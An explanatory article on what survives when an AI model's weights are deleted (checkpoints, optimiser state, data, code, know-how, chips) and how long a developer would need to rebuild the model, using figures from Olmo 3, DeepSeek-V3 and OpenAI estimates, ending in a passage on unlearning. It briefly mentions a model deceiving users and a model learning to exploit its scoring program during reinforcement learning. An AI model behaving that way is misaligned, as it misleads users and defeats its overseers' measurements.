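# Does deleting an AI model's weights matter if the training data, code and checkpoints remain?

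## What is deleted with a model's weights, and what is left?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it computes with, and their values are set during training. A large language model can have hundreds of billions of them, and anyone who has the file that stores them can run the model. Developers, regulators and courts sometimes have reason to destroy this file, because the developer may have trained the model on data it had no right to use or the model may turn out to be dangerous. Destroying the file may not achieve much, however, because the training data, code and checkpoints can remain.

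Suppose a company deletes every known copy of its language model's final weights and shuts the service down. It still has the training data, the code, the staff who trained the model and the chips they used. How much the company has lost depends on which other files it kept and how much work those files would save in rebuilding the model.

### From raw text to a released model

Commercial developers rarely publish a list of what their training runs leave on disk. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, does, because it releases nearly everything. For *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), it published the data, code, logs and intermediate files behind language models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Companies probably store the same kinds of material.

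The Olmo team gathered web pages, scientific PDFs and code, removed duplicates and poor material, and kept a pool of about 9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). From this pool they built a training mix of nearly 6 trillion tokens, in which better documents could appear more than once. The pool, the mix and the filtering programs stay on disk when the weights are deleted. Someone who loses the mix can rebuild it from the pool with the programs, but losing the pool is worse because the web changes and a second collection would not match the first.

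The next step is pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text. Ettinger and colleagues followed it with two shorter stages, one on selected material such as mathematics and code and one on long documents. The result is the base model, which can continue a text but does not yet work as an assistant. Because clusters crash, the training program regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights partway through training, often with the data needed to resume. It also logs the run. By the end there are many checkpoints, and the later ones are usable models.

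Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or agent. The Olmo team first trained on worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program rewards the good attempts. Each step has its own dataset and produces its own checkpoint. The team also ran the steps several times, trying four learning rates in parallel for the first step, because theory gives little guidance on the right settings. Unless someone deletes them, the models from the rejected runs stay on disk, and some of them will be very close to the released model. Saved runs are also useful in practice. After the first release, the team resumed its best reinforcement learning run and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think.

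A model that has been in service also leaves behind stored outputs. These can be used for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires similar abilities. Anthropic disclosed that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude for this purpose, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. A developer that keeps the conversation logs of its own deleted model already has similar material for distillation.

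### What a checkpoint contains

The training program needs more than the weights to carry on where it stopped. Most language models train with a method called Adam, or a close variant. For each weight *w* the program works out a gradient *g*, which is the slope of the model's error with respect to that weight, and updates two running averages:

*m* ← β₁*m* + (1 − β₁)*g*

*v* ← β₂*v* + (1 − β₂)*g*²

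The optimiser then moves the weight by roughly η·*m*/√*v* against the slope, where η is the learning rate. The averages *m* and *v* are the optimiser state. They smooth out noise in individual gradients and give each weight its own step size.

*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) itemises one checkpoint of a model with 166.7 billion weights. The weights take 621 GiB (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte), and *m* and *v* take another 621 GiB each, for a total of 1,863 GiB. The rest of the checkpoint takes about 0.04 GiB and consists of the step counter, the position in the data, the state of the random-number generator, the settings and the list of data files. This information lets the program continue with the right document in the right order.

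The checkpoint does not include the 16-bit version of the weights that the model computes with, which the program recreates by rounding the stored 32-bit numbers. So if the company in the example erased a 16-bit release file on Monday but kept the last checkpoint of its final training run (the run that produced the released model), it deleted only a copy, because converting the checkpoint gives the same weights without further training. Some developers merge several checkpoints to make the released model, and anyone who still has those checkpoints can recreate the model by repeating the merge.

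Optimiser state matters more for resuming a training run than for using the model. *LLMTailor* (2026), a paper on saving checkpoints more efficiently, warns of large spikes and noisy updates when training resumes without it, and *DataStates-LLM* (2026) treats it as essential for a successful restart. But people routinely fine-tune downloaded models with a fresh optimiser and no access to the original state. A deletion order that covered the optimiser state but not the weights would therefore accomplish very little.

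### The recipe and what no file holds

The recipe is everything written down that is needed to repeat the training: the datasets, their mix and order, the code, the settings and the logs. The code records only part of this. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), the report on a 120-billion-weight model called LightningLM, distinguishes the public weights and code from internal logs, checkpoints and session records, which document how the model was made in more detail than code can. Anyone using the public code must also supply their own data and computing power.

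*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on 48 training runs whose recipes and test results are public but whose weights are not, so anyone who wants those models has to train them again. The company on Tuesday is in much the same position if it has wiped its checkpoints thoroughly, except that it also employs the people who did the work.

The staff also keep their know-how, which is what they have learned about making training work, whether or not they wrote it down. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) examined how a company could protect such knowledge from theft, and found it much harder to protect than weights. A single training recipe may exist in code, internal documents and people's memories, and some of the most valuable ideas are compact enough to leak in a casual conversation. The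 study was about theft, but the same properties also prevent deletion, because nobody can erase knowledge that is stored on dozens of laptops and remembered by dozens of people.

Know-how also has a limit. According to the RAND team, a recipe is valuable only to someone with enough chips, data and engineering talent to carry it out. Access to chips is therefore the other thing, besides know-how, that remains after the deletion and isn't a file. Although nobody can delete that access, an outsider can take it away.

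| What survives | What it lets its holder do | Can anyone delete it? |
|---|---|---|
| A forgotten copy of the final weights | Run the model at once | Yes, if someone finds every copy; no after a public release |
| Last checkpoint of the final training run | Recover the final weights by converting a file | Yes, on the same condition |
| Earlier checkpoints with optimiser state | Resume training from that point | Yes, though there may be hundreds |
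| Base model | Skip pretraining and repeat only post-training | Yes, unless the developer has published it |
| Fine-tuned versions and rejected candidates | Run a close relative of the deleted model | Yes, though customers may hold some |
| Data pool and mix | Train again on the same material | The company's copy, yes; the public sources remain |
| Code, settings and logs | Repeat the run without the experiments that led to it | In principle; copies spread across laptops and backups |
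| Stored outputs | Distil a new model from the old one's answers | The company's copy, yes; users keep theirs |
| Know-how | Reconstruct missing parts of the recipe and avoid old mistakes | No |
| Access to chips | Carry out whatever above requires training | No, but a supplier or government can cut it off |

Even a "yes" in the last column is a matter of degree. The US standards agency NIST, in the 2025 draft of its *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, defines erasure as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort", so someone who tries harder might still recover it. Finding the copies is often harder than erasing them. Pastis (2023), in *A.I.'s un-learning problem*, quotes the AI specialist Lance Elliot as saying that other digital copies of a deleted model probably exist and that reinstating one is easy. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report*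 (2026) describe open models whose developers released data, code and checkpoints from successive stages of training. Those developers cannot delete the copies that other people have downloaded.

### When a rebuilt model counts as the same

"Rebuilding the model" is ambiguous unless we specify in what way the new model must match the old one. We could judge whether the two are equivalent by any of three standards.

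The strictest standard is identical weights, where every number is the same. A copy or a conversion meets it, but retraining normally does not. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with brain data, has a public training corpus and recorded settings, but its results are still not bit-for-bit identical when the training runs on different devices.

Similar capabilities means that the new model can do the same tasks about as well, within a margin that somebody has to specify.

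A retrained model behaves similarly if it also responds in the same way, with the same refusals, habits and errors. This is harder to achieve than equal test scores. *AI model disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ways to remove the effects of data from a model, points out that even when a developer retrains on the same data, slight disturbances in training can change the model's behaviour enough to disrupt the systems that customers have built on it.

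A privacy regulator cares about a model's weights because they may carry traces of people's records. Pastis describes an early case in which the UK Biobank, a health database of 500,000 volunteers, wrote to the Stanford scientist James Zou that some participants had withdrawn and wanted their data out of use. Zou had already trained a model on it. Restoring the identical file would defeat such a request, but so would training a new model on the same records, even if its weights were entirely different. The regulator ultimately cares about which data went in, so checking for identical weights is necessary but too narrow. A new model with the same capabilities and none of the disputed data is a good outcome. Achille and colleagues describe this remedy and note that a checkpoint from before the disputed data entered training reduces the retraining needed. An early checkpoint can therefore be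 harmless, while a late one is as objectionable as the final weights.

A competitor wants to know whether the company can sell a comparable product again, which takes a model with similar capabilities but not the identical weights. A safety official's concern depends on the danger. If the model could help somebody build a weapon, any model with similar capabilities brings the danger back, whatever data it was trained on. If the problem was a disposition, such as deceiving users, the danger returns only if a new model behaves similarly, which a retrained model might or might not do.

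Reconstruction time is the time from deletion until an equivalent model is running. It has no single value for a given model, since it varies with the standard, with what survived and with who holds it. A rough way to break it down is

reconstruction time ≈ preparation + (computation still to do ÷ computing speed available) + testing and repeats

If a forgotten copy or a final checkpoint survives, no training has to be repeated. With only the data and code, the model has to be trained again from the start. Training the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days on roughly a thousand chips, including testing.

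### Two opposed intuitions

Many people's first reaction is that deleting the weights achieves little if the means of recreating them survive, because an organisation that can repeat the training has lost only time and electricity. Spending figures lend this some support. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research and development spending on computing in 2024, and about 12% and 23% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax in roughly the following year. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released, and the lessons from that work remain after a model's weights are deleted. These figures cover all of a company's research, so they do not show how much of the work behind any particular model survives its deletion. The knowledge that such a model can be built also remains. Windows Central, in *Sam Altman says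 OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"*, reports a remark by the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam that merely finding out that someone else has done a thing makes it immensely easier to do.

The opposing view is that deleting the weights is worthwhile even if the model can eventually be rebuilt, because rebuilding it takes time and money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish weights, which give their holder a capability to use immediately, from insights, which give the capacity to build one. Building one also requires a decision to go ahead, a budget, a large cluster and a team willing to do the work, and any of these can fall through or attract attention. A thief who finds the training recipe but has no chips gains little in the short term, whereas a thief who finds the weights only has to rent enough hardware to run them.

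The length of the delay also depends on when the weights are deleted. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, argues that a capability usually gets cheaper to copy once someone has shown it is possible, because chips and training methods improve and knowledge of how to do it spreads. If so, the same deletion would cause less delay in three years than it does now, even if the company's surviving files stayed unchanged.

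## How quickly could the developer rebuild the model from what it kept?

A developer that still has the last checkpoint of its final training run only has to convert a file. Otherwise it has to train again. Developers record how long the first run took, and training programs run at a fairly steady speed, so simple arithmetic is enough to estimate most of the retraining time.

Engineers measure a run in chip-hours, one chip-hour being one chip at work for one hour. Suppose the original run took *H* chip-hours, the surviving checkpoint comes from a fraction *f* of the way through, and the developer can put *N* chips of the same kind to work. Then

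days left = (1 − *f*) × *H* ÷ (24 × *N*)

Post-training, testing and set-up take extra time. In the formula, doubling the number of chips halves the training time. This is roughly true near the size of the original cluster, but adding chips can't shorten a run indefinitely, because the chips spend a growing share of their time exchanging results.

### Worked examples

Olmo 3 is a convenient test case because Ettinger and colleagues published the elapsed time of each stage for the model with 32 billion weights. The main pretraining stage covered 5.5 trillion tokens. It ran for 9.5 days on 512 of Nvidia's H100 chips and then for 35 days on 1,024 of them, so

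*H* = 24 × (9.5 × 512 + 35 × 1,024) ≈ 977,000 chip-hours

If the team lost every checkpoint but had all 1,024 chips from the first day, this stage would take 977,000 ÷ (24 × 1,024), or about 40 days. With a checkpoint from 90% of the way through, it would take four days. The two shorter pretraining stages would add 2.5 days, including the time to merge and test checkpoints, and post-training would add about nine. A complete rebuild would therefore take about 51 days, slightly less than the original 56 because the first run started on half the cluster.

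These figures include time lost to crashes, restarts and other engineering problems, which took up roughly a fifth of the total. At the speed the team reports, 1,960 tokens per second on each chip, training on 5.5 trillion tokens should need only about 780,000 chip-hours. A second run without these problems would finish the main stage in 32 days instead of 40, though a developer would be unwise to plan on that.

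DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, took only a little longer. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours of pretraining on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. At that rate, all of pretraining takes 54 days, and finishing it from a checkpoint at 90% takes 5.4 days. The reported hours are consistent with the $5.576 million training cost that Ettinger and colleagues quote, which pays for 2.788 million chip-hours at $2 each. Everything after pretraining therefore took less than 5% of the total chip-hours.

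For the largest models of that period, the chip counts and training times are estimates. In an analysis of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5's training run took 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. If it took 120 days on 70,000 chips, it used about 200 million chip-hours, roughly 200 times as many as Olmo 3. OpenAI could then have repeated the run in 120 days on the same cluster, or finished it in 12 days from a checkpoint saved 90% of the way through. On 10,000 chips, the full run would have taken more than two years.

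The time for a complete rebuild grows much more slowly than the size of the model, because developers use more chips to train bigger models. With a cluster of the original size, pretraining takes between six weeks and five months in these three cases. A developer with a much smaller cluster would need much longer, and might not be able to rebuild the largest models at all without a checkpoint.

### What each surviving file saves

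The table shows the same calculations for Olmo 3 on 1,024 chips, with separate columns for Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3.1 Think. The team made Olmo 3.1 Think by continuing reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips. Neither column includes set-up.

| What the developer kept | What it must redo | Days to Olmo 3 Think | Days to Olmo 3.1 Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Post-training | 9 | 30 |
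| Checkpoint at 90% of the main stage | The last tenth, both short stages, post-training | 15 | 36 |
| Checkpoint at 50% | Half the main stage and everything after it | 31 | 52 |
| Checkpoint at 10% | Nearly everything | 47 | 68 |
| Data and code only | Everything | 51 | 72 |
| Code only | Everything, after collecting and preparing new data | 51 plus data work | 72 plus data work |

All of these figures are for a model with similar capabilities. They don't cover whether the rebuilt model would be identical to the deleted one or behave the same way.

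### If the base model survives

A developer with the base model can skip pretraining and start with post-training. For Olmo 3 Think that saves 42 of the 51 days.

The logs also reduce the compute needed for a second attempt. In the first step, training on worked examples, each of the Olmo team's four trial runs used 256 chips for 36 hours, and testing and merging took about 12 hours more. A team that knows which learning rate worked best can run that one alone, using a quarter of the chips. The step still takes 36 hours unless the team spreads it over the freed chips. The next step, training on pairs of better and worse answers, needed about 18 hours for a full set of trials but took several days in practice because the cluster was unstable. Reinforcement learning then took about five days, including at least one lost to similar problems.

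For a long time, post-training added little to the computation needed to rebuild a model. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used to get about 100 times as much computation in pretraining as in post-training. If post-training takes *r* times as much computation as pretraining, a developer that kept the base model still has to redo *r* ÷ (1 + *r*) of the total computation, which is about 1% at the old ratio.

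The ratio began to change around September 2024, when developers found ways to use large amounts of reinforcement learning to improve models that reason step by step. Epoch AI mentions an estimate that developers could increase this computation tenfold every four months. At that pace, *r* would go from 0.01 to 1 in eight months, and a developer with the base model would still have half the computation to do. Epoch expected the growth to slow within about a year, because reinforcement learning would by then use a large part of the total budget. Companies seldom publish the ratio for their best models, so the current figure is uncertain, but it is surely far above 1%.

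Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently, because the model spends most of the time writing out attempts. To convert computation into cost, Denain and Wu assume that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. At the middle of each range, the same arithmetic takes two to seven times as many chip-hours in reinforcement learning as in pretraining.

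Extra chips also help less here. The model has to finish its attempts before the program can score them and update the weights, and each round starts from the weights the previous round produced. The 21 additional days of training for Olmo 3.1 Think used only about 113,000 chip-hours, 11% of what pretraining used, but made the project more than a third longer. If the team still had the base model, it would save 82% of the time needed to rebuild Olmo 3 Think but only 58% for Olmo 3.1 Think.

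The loss of ability can also be large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which predicted text about equally well after pretraining. They scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. If OpenAI had deleted o3 and kept only a base model, it would have had to repeat that training, using problems and scoring programs that take time to design. A base model without its post-training data is therefore less useful for rebuilding than the table suggests.

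### If a pretraining checkpoint survives

To resume a training run halfway, the developer has to know the learning rate at that point, because the rate changes during training. A high rate early on lets the model learn quickly, and lowering it later lets the weights settle. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo model, the rate rose to its peak over the first 2,000 steps and then fell along a cosine curve towards a tenth of the peak. It was roughly 60% of the peak halfway through the run and about 15% when the run was 90% complete.

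With a complete checkpoint, the training program resumes the learning-rate schedule where it stopped. If the step count or the settings are missing, the developer has to estimate the learning rate. If the estimate is too high, the model loses some of its earlier progress, and if it is too low, the model learns little from the remaining text.

The estimate doesn't have to be perfect. The Olmo team changed its schedules midway through training, and both models turned out well. For the 7-billion-weight model, it stretched the second half of a 5-trillion-token schedule so that the whole schedule covered 5.93 trillion. For the larger model, it stopped at 5.5 trillion tokens on a 5.93-trillion-token schedule. Some developers avoid the problem by holding the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowering it only at the end. They can then resume from any checkpoint in the constant part and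 finish when they like.

The optimiser state may be missing too, since developers sometimes keep only the weights of older checkpoints to save space. The two running averages, *m* and *v*, then restart from zero. An average with the constant β covers about the last 1 ÷ (1 − β) steps. With common settings that is 10 steps for *m* and between 20 and 1,000 for *v*, so both recover quickly. Until then, the program may take badly scaled steps, which would cause the spikes that *LLMTailor* warns of.

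A careful engineer would start with a very low learning rate and raise it gradually, as at the start of a training run. If this took another 2,000 steps at about 8 million tokens each, it would use 16 billion tokens, or 0.3% of the Olmo run, and take about three hours on the full cluster. If the first attempt fails, the team may lose a few days.

Early checkpoints save little time. One from 10% of the way through training saves the Olmo team four days out of 51. An early checkpoint is mainly useful if it predates data that the developer has to stop using, but often it doesn't. Developers usually shuffle their training mix, so a source used in the main stage will have reached the model within the first hours, and the last checkpoint trained without it is close to *f* = 0. If the disputed material was used only in the short stage on mathematics, code and other selected documents, the developer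 can restart from the end of the main stage. The Olmo team would then need about 12 days to rebuild without the material.

### If only the data and code survive

The developer now has to repeat the whole training run, but not the research that led up to it. Before a final run, a team does expensive experiments to choose the documents, their proportions, the model design and the learning rate, and the resulting choices can be stored in a settings file.

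The Olmo team developed its recipe on models with 7 billion weights or fewer and then quickly applied it to the large one. To choose data, it trained even smaller models, with up to 1 billion weights, on up to 100 billion tokens. Each took less than a thousandth of the final run's computation, but a team needs a great many such experiments. The 56 days of the original run include almost none of this work, so a complete rebuild takes nearly as long as the original run but costs much less than the original project.

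How much less depends on the developer. The estimates by Denain and Wu of the final runs' share of research computing are the best evidence, so it is worth knowing how they arrived at them. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on research computing when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax had spent $141 million in a year and Z.ai $216 million. For each model that the companies released, Denain and Wu then estimated the cost of the final run as

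cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Operations are the individual calculations in the run, and utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that the program achieves. Outsiders do not know the exact utilisation or price, so the two analysts drew 50,000 random combinations from plausible ranges, with prices mostly between $1.50 and $3.00. They matched each year of spending with the models released a quarter later, because companies pay for the computing some months before a release.

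The final training runs accounted for 22.6% of spending on research computing at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which 9.6% went to final training runs.

The MiniMax figure is uncertain because a large part of it comes from a single video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That is somewhat too low, because the analysts removed the Hailuo runs from the training costs but couldn't remove Hailuo research from the total.

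The OpenAI figure comes from reports about documents the company showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over. Epoch AI also had to guess how many years OpenAI's accountants had spread the cost of research computing over, and it assumed two. Over four years, the total would be about $7 billion, and the final runs would account for about 7% of it. All three figures measure money. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs' share of the calculations is probably higher than their share of the spending.

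Even allowing for large errors in the estimates, final runs took well under half of the spending at all three companies. If OpenAI had lost the weights of every model in the 2024 estimate and kept the rest, repeating the final runs would have cost roughly $500 million, compared with $5 billion for that year's research. This comparison somewhat overstates the savings, because part of the $5 billion went to research for other models. But it also leaves out the salaries of the people who ran the experiments, most of which the developer would not have to pay again.

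### If the data is gone too

The developer can train the model the same way as before, but it first has to put together a new dataset. It can collect web pages again and run the old filtering programs on them, or start from one of the large collections that the Allen Institute for AI and others have published. Licensed books, customer records and the problems written for reinforcement learning are harder to replace. If the developer kept the deleted model's answers, it can use them to fill some of the gaps.

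The quality of any replacement training data matters a great deal. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using different combinations of published model recipes and public datasets, with one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. The newer datasets reduced the computation needed for a given test score by a factor of 12.0, while the newer recipes (the model's design, optimiser and settings) reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

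By these figures, a developer that went from 2025 data back to 2019 data would need 12 times as much computation, and the 40 days of the main Olmo stage would become about 16 months. Deleting data can thus do more harm than deleting code. But a company that lost its 2019 dataset in 2025 could have downloaded a far better one for free, so losing data does the most harm when the data is recent or unpublished.

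The result comes from tiny models. Training the largest took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for Olmo 3, and the tests were fairly easy multiple-choice questions, so the exact factors may not hold for large models. Patel and Han also looked only at pretraining, so their figures don't measure the effect of losing a collection of reinforcement learning problems.

### The cost of the same capability falls

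So far the sums assume that the developer starts at once. If it waits, reaching the same level of capability gets cheaper, because researchers keep finding better data and training methods. If the computation needed halves every *h* months, then after *t* months it is

*H*(*t*) = *H* × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, estimates *h* from more than 200 published test results between 2012 and 2023. Its central estimate is about 8 months, which is faster than chips improved over the same period. At that rate, two years of progress would cut the main Olmo stage from 40 days to five, even on the same chips.

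The 90% interval runs from 2 to 22 months. At 22 months the stage would still take 19 days, while at 2 months it would take a quarter of an hour, which is implausible. A more recent review, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, finds that the computation needed for a given capability falls several times over each year, and possibly by a factor of ten or more. According to the review, some estimates could change by almost an order of magnitude under different statistical assumptions. The experiment by Patel and Han implies a slower pace. Its two factors multiply to about 44 over six years, which is a halving every 13 months. The computation needed is clearly falling, but we can't say to within a factor of several how far it will have fallen in two years.

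A developer that runs the old code on the old data saves only through faster chips. To save more, it has to change the training recipe and build a newer design with similar capabilities. That takes some new research, unless the developer has already done it for its next model.

In November 2026, OpenAI published figures that bear on how fast this is happening at a leading laboratory. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gave the pretraining loss of the company's base models, in the hope that developers would agree on limits based on it. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". We give the model the first three words and look up the probability *p* that it assigned to "chocolate". If *p* is 0.25, this word contributes −ln 0.25,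 or about 1.39. The loss is the average over all *n* words or pieces of words in the test text:

loss = −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI models since GPT-3.5. The losses were measured on code from OpenAI's own codebase that the company had kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token therefore rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

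By OpenAI's measure, the company's base models hardly improved for a long time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 were close together although almost three years separated them, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training. A company that lost its latest base model in those years could have gone back to one several years older without losing much. That has not been true since early 2026. A base model from late 2025 would already be well behind, so a developer that had deleted it would have little reason to recreate it.

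The record has several weaknesses as evidence about cost. It shows loss by date, not by the amount of computation, and a developer can lower the loss by using more computation as well as by using it more efficiently. Raschka would like to see the same chart with computation on the horizontal axis, which is what we would need here. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, that the figures may not correct for this, and that the sample of test text was small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend in the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

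gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation for the bend in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong. gw argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to train larger base models and then solved the problem, so that the gains from two years of ordinary research arrived at once and the company had plenty of unused room to scale up. If so, the steep part of the curve reflects a temporary catch-up, and projecting the cost of a rebuild from it would be a mistake.

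Broader measures of ability don't show the same bend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers hypothesized in a December 2026 research note that this mismatch arises because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Kaplan, who published a loss curve for Anthropic's models in reply to OpenAI, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Loss is a good guide to how long a base model stays competitive but a poor guide to the finished product.

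Models with public weights make it easier to study how much a developer can gain from an old base model through better post-training. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared open models whose base models had the same loss. Later models still scored higher on an index of capabilities, and the score rose about 52% as fast as that of the best open models overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. Ivanov isn't sure that this carries over to the leading companies. If it does, a developer that deletes an assistant, keeps the base model and post-trains it again a year later should get a better assistant than the one it deleted, for roughly the cost of post-training.

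### What slows a rebuild

The clearest obstacle is that the developer's chips are already in use. The formula divides by *N*, the number of chips that management will take away from other work. With 256 chips instead of 1,024, the main Olmo stage takes 159 days. Even OpenAI has had to ration computing. Epoch AI thinks that competition and a lack of time and computing for experiments kept the company from applying its new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. A company in that position would have to postpone its next model to recreate an old one. It would probably do so if the deleted model earned most of its revenue and no successor was close. Otherwise it would make more sense to use the chips for the successor and leave customers with an older model for a while.

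Data licences can lapse before the developer retrains the model. If its licence to train on a news archive has expired, for example, the developer may still have the files but can't lawfully use them. It then has to find replacement documents and run small experiments to check that the new mix works as well as the old. This adds preparation time but doesn't change the training time.

The loss of experienced staff is harder to measure. A new team can learn from good logs what the old one did, but is less likely to learn why. For example, in the Olmo settings, the learning rate for the 32-billion-weight model peaked at twice the rate for the 7-billion-weight one, although engineers normally expect a larger model to need a lower rate. Ettinger and colleagues call this unintuitive and explain that the larger model also processed twice as many tokens per step, which partly compensates. A newcomer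 who found the number in a settings file without that explanation might well mistake it for a typo and lower it.

Old code can also stop working because it relies on particular versions of other software. If the original cluster is gone, the team may have to adapt the code to a different type of chip and test it again. This hardly matters for a run from last month, but updating the code for a three-year-old run could take longer than resuming training from a late checkpoint.

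Finally, failed runs add time. If each attempt fails with probability *q* and each failure wastes *c* days, the expected delay is *c* × *q* ÷ (1 − *q*). In pretraining, *c* is usually small because the team can go back to the last checkpoint. In reinforcement learning, a team may notice only after weeks that the model has learned to exploit the scoring program, and then has to start the stage again. If each attempt has a one-in-four chance of wasting 20 days, the expected delay is about a week. The risk should be lower than it was the first time, though. If gw is right, OpenAI's two years of trouble came from trying to train larger models than it had before, whereas a team repeating a successful run knows that its settings once worked and can compare its progress with the old logs from the first day.

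## Would the retrained model be the same model?

If a developer trains a model twice with the same code and data, the two sets of weights will normally differ. The two models will probably get similar test scores but differ in finer behaviour, such as which requests they refuse. A developer can repeat a run exactly, but only if it prepared for this before the first run.

### Why a second run gives different weights

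Training starts from random weights, which the program generates from a number called the seed. A different seed gives different initial weights. The program usually shuffles the documents with a seed too, so retraining may use the same text in a different order. If the seeds were recorded, reusing them removes both differences, at least on the same kind of machine.

Rounding is harder to control. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round the result of almost every calculation. The usual 64-bit format holds about 16 significant digits, so it can't represent 10¹⁶ + 1 and rounds it to 10¹⁶. The result of adding three numbers can therefore depend on the order:

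(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0

(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1

Language models train with much less precision. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the same thing happens with 256 in place of 10¹⁶.

Each training step involves very long sums, which the program splits across many processors. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a later DeepSeek model, explains that results typically vary because processors add their parts to a shared total in whatever order they finish, mostly while the program calculates gradients. The layout of the cluster also affects the results. *CertiSum* (2026), a paper on reproducible training with 4-bit numbers, reports that both the loss and the words the model produces change when the model is split across four chips instead of two during training.

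Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a difference in the last digit of a weight affects every later step. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), a study of image generators, cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing one bit of the initial weights led to a vastly different final model.

### What exact repetition needs

To get the same weights, the developer has to repeat every calculation in the same order on the same inputs. This requires the random seeds, the learning rate at each step, a record of which documents went into which batch, and software that adds numbers in a fixed order.

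Reproducing the same model may also require the same hardware. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes determinism, getting the same result every time on one machine, from reproducibility, getting it on different kinds of machine as well. Most training software has a deterministic mode, but two kinds of chip can still produce different results. To calculate *a* × *b* + *c*, for example, a chip can round once, at the end, or twice, after the multiplication and after the addition. Apple's graphics chips replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. The same seed also produces different random numbers on different chips, because each manufacturer supplies its own generator.

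Donaghy's team at the company Gensyn wrote software that handles all of this identically on every supported chip. The team used it to train Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens, which took 29.5 days on 48 Nvidia H100 chips. Engineering problems interrupted the run several times, and after each restart the team compared hashes of the repeated steps with the original hashes. (A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice it changes if any bit of the file changes.) Gensyn published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, so outsiders can repeat any step on an ordinary computer and check the result. Repeating the whole run on one machine would take years, but a developer with a similar cluster could do it in about a month.

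The software made training about five times slower than ordinary software on the same chips. Determinism on a single type of chip slows training less. *DASH* (2026), a paper on speeding up deterministic training, reports that the deterministic mode reduces throughput by up to 37.9%, but that companies increasingly use it as standard practice. DeepSeek wrote its own deterministic operations, partly to make bugs easier to find, and reports minimal overhead.

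Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because the model learns from text it wrote itself. If rounding changes one word of an attempt, the model trains on different text from then on. *DeepSeek-V4* describes software that removes one cause of this by giving each token exactly the same result wherever it sits in a batch.

A large developer can therefore afford to make a training run exactly repeatable, but it has to decide to do so before the first run. If the original run used ordinary software, switching to deterministic software later won't reproduce that run exactly, because nobody recorded the order in which the chips added numbers.

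### Records that can both remove data and restore a model

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) presents a method for removing particular examples from a trained model by repeating training steps exactly. The method is meant to produce a model that matches, bit for bit, what the original run would have produced if those examples had contributed nothing.

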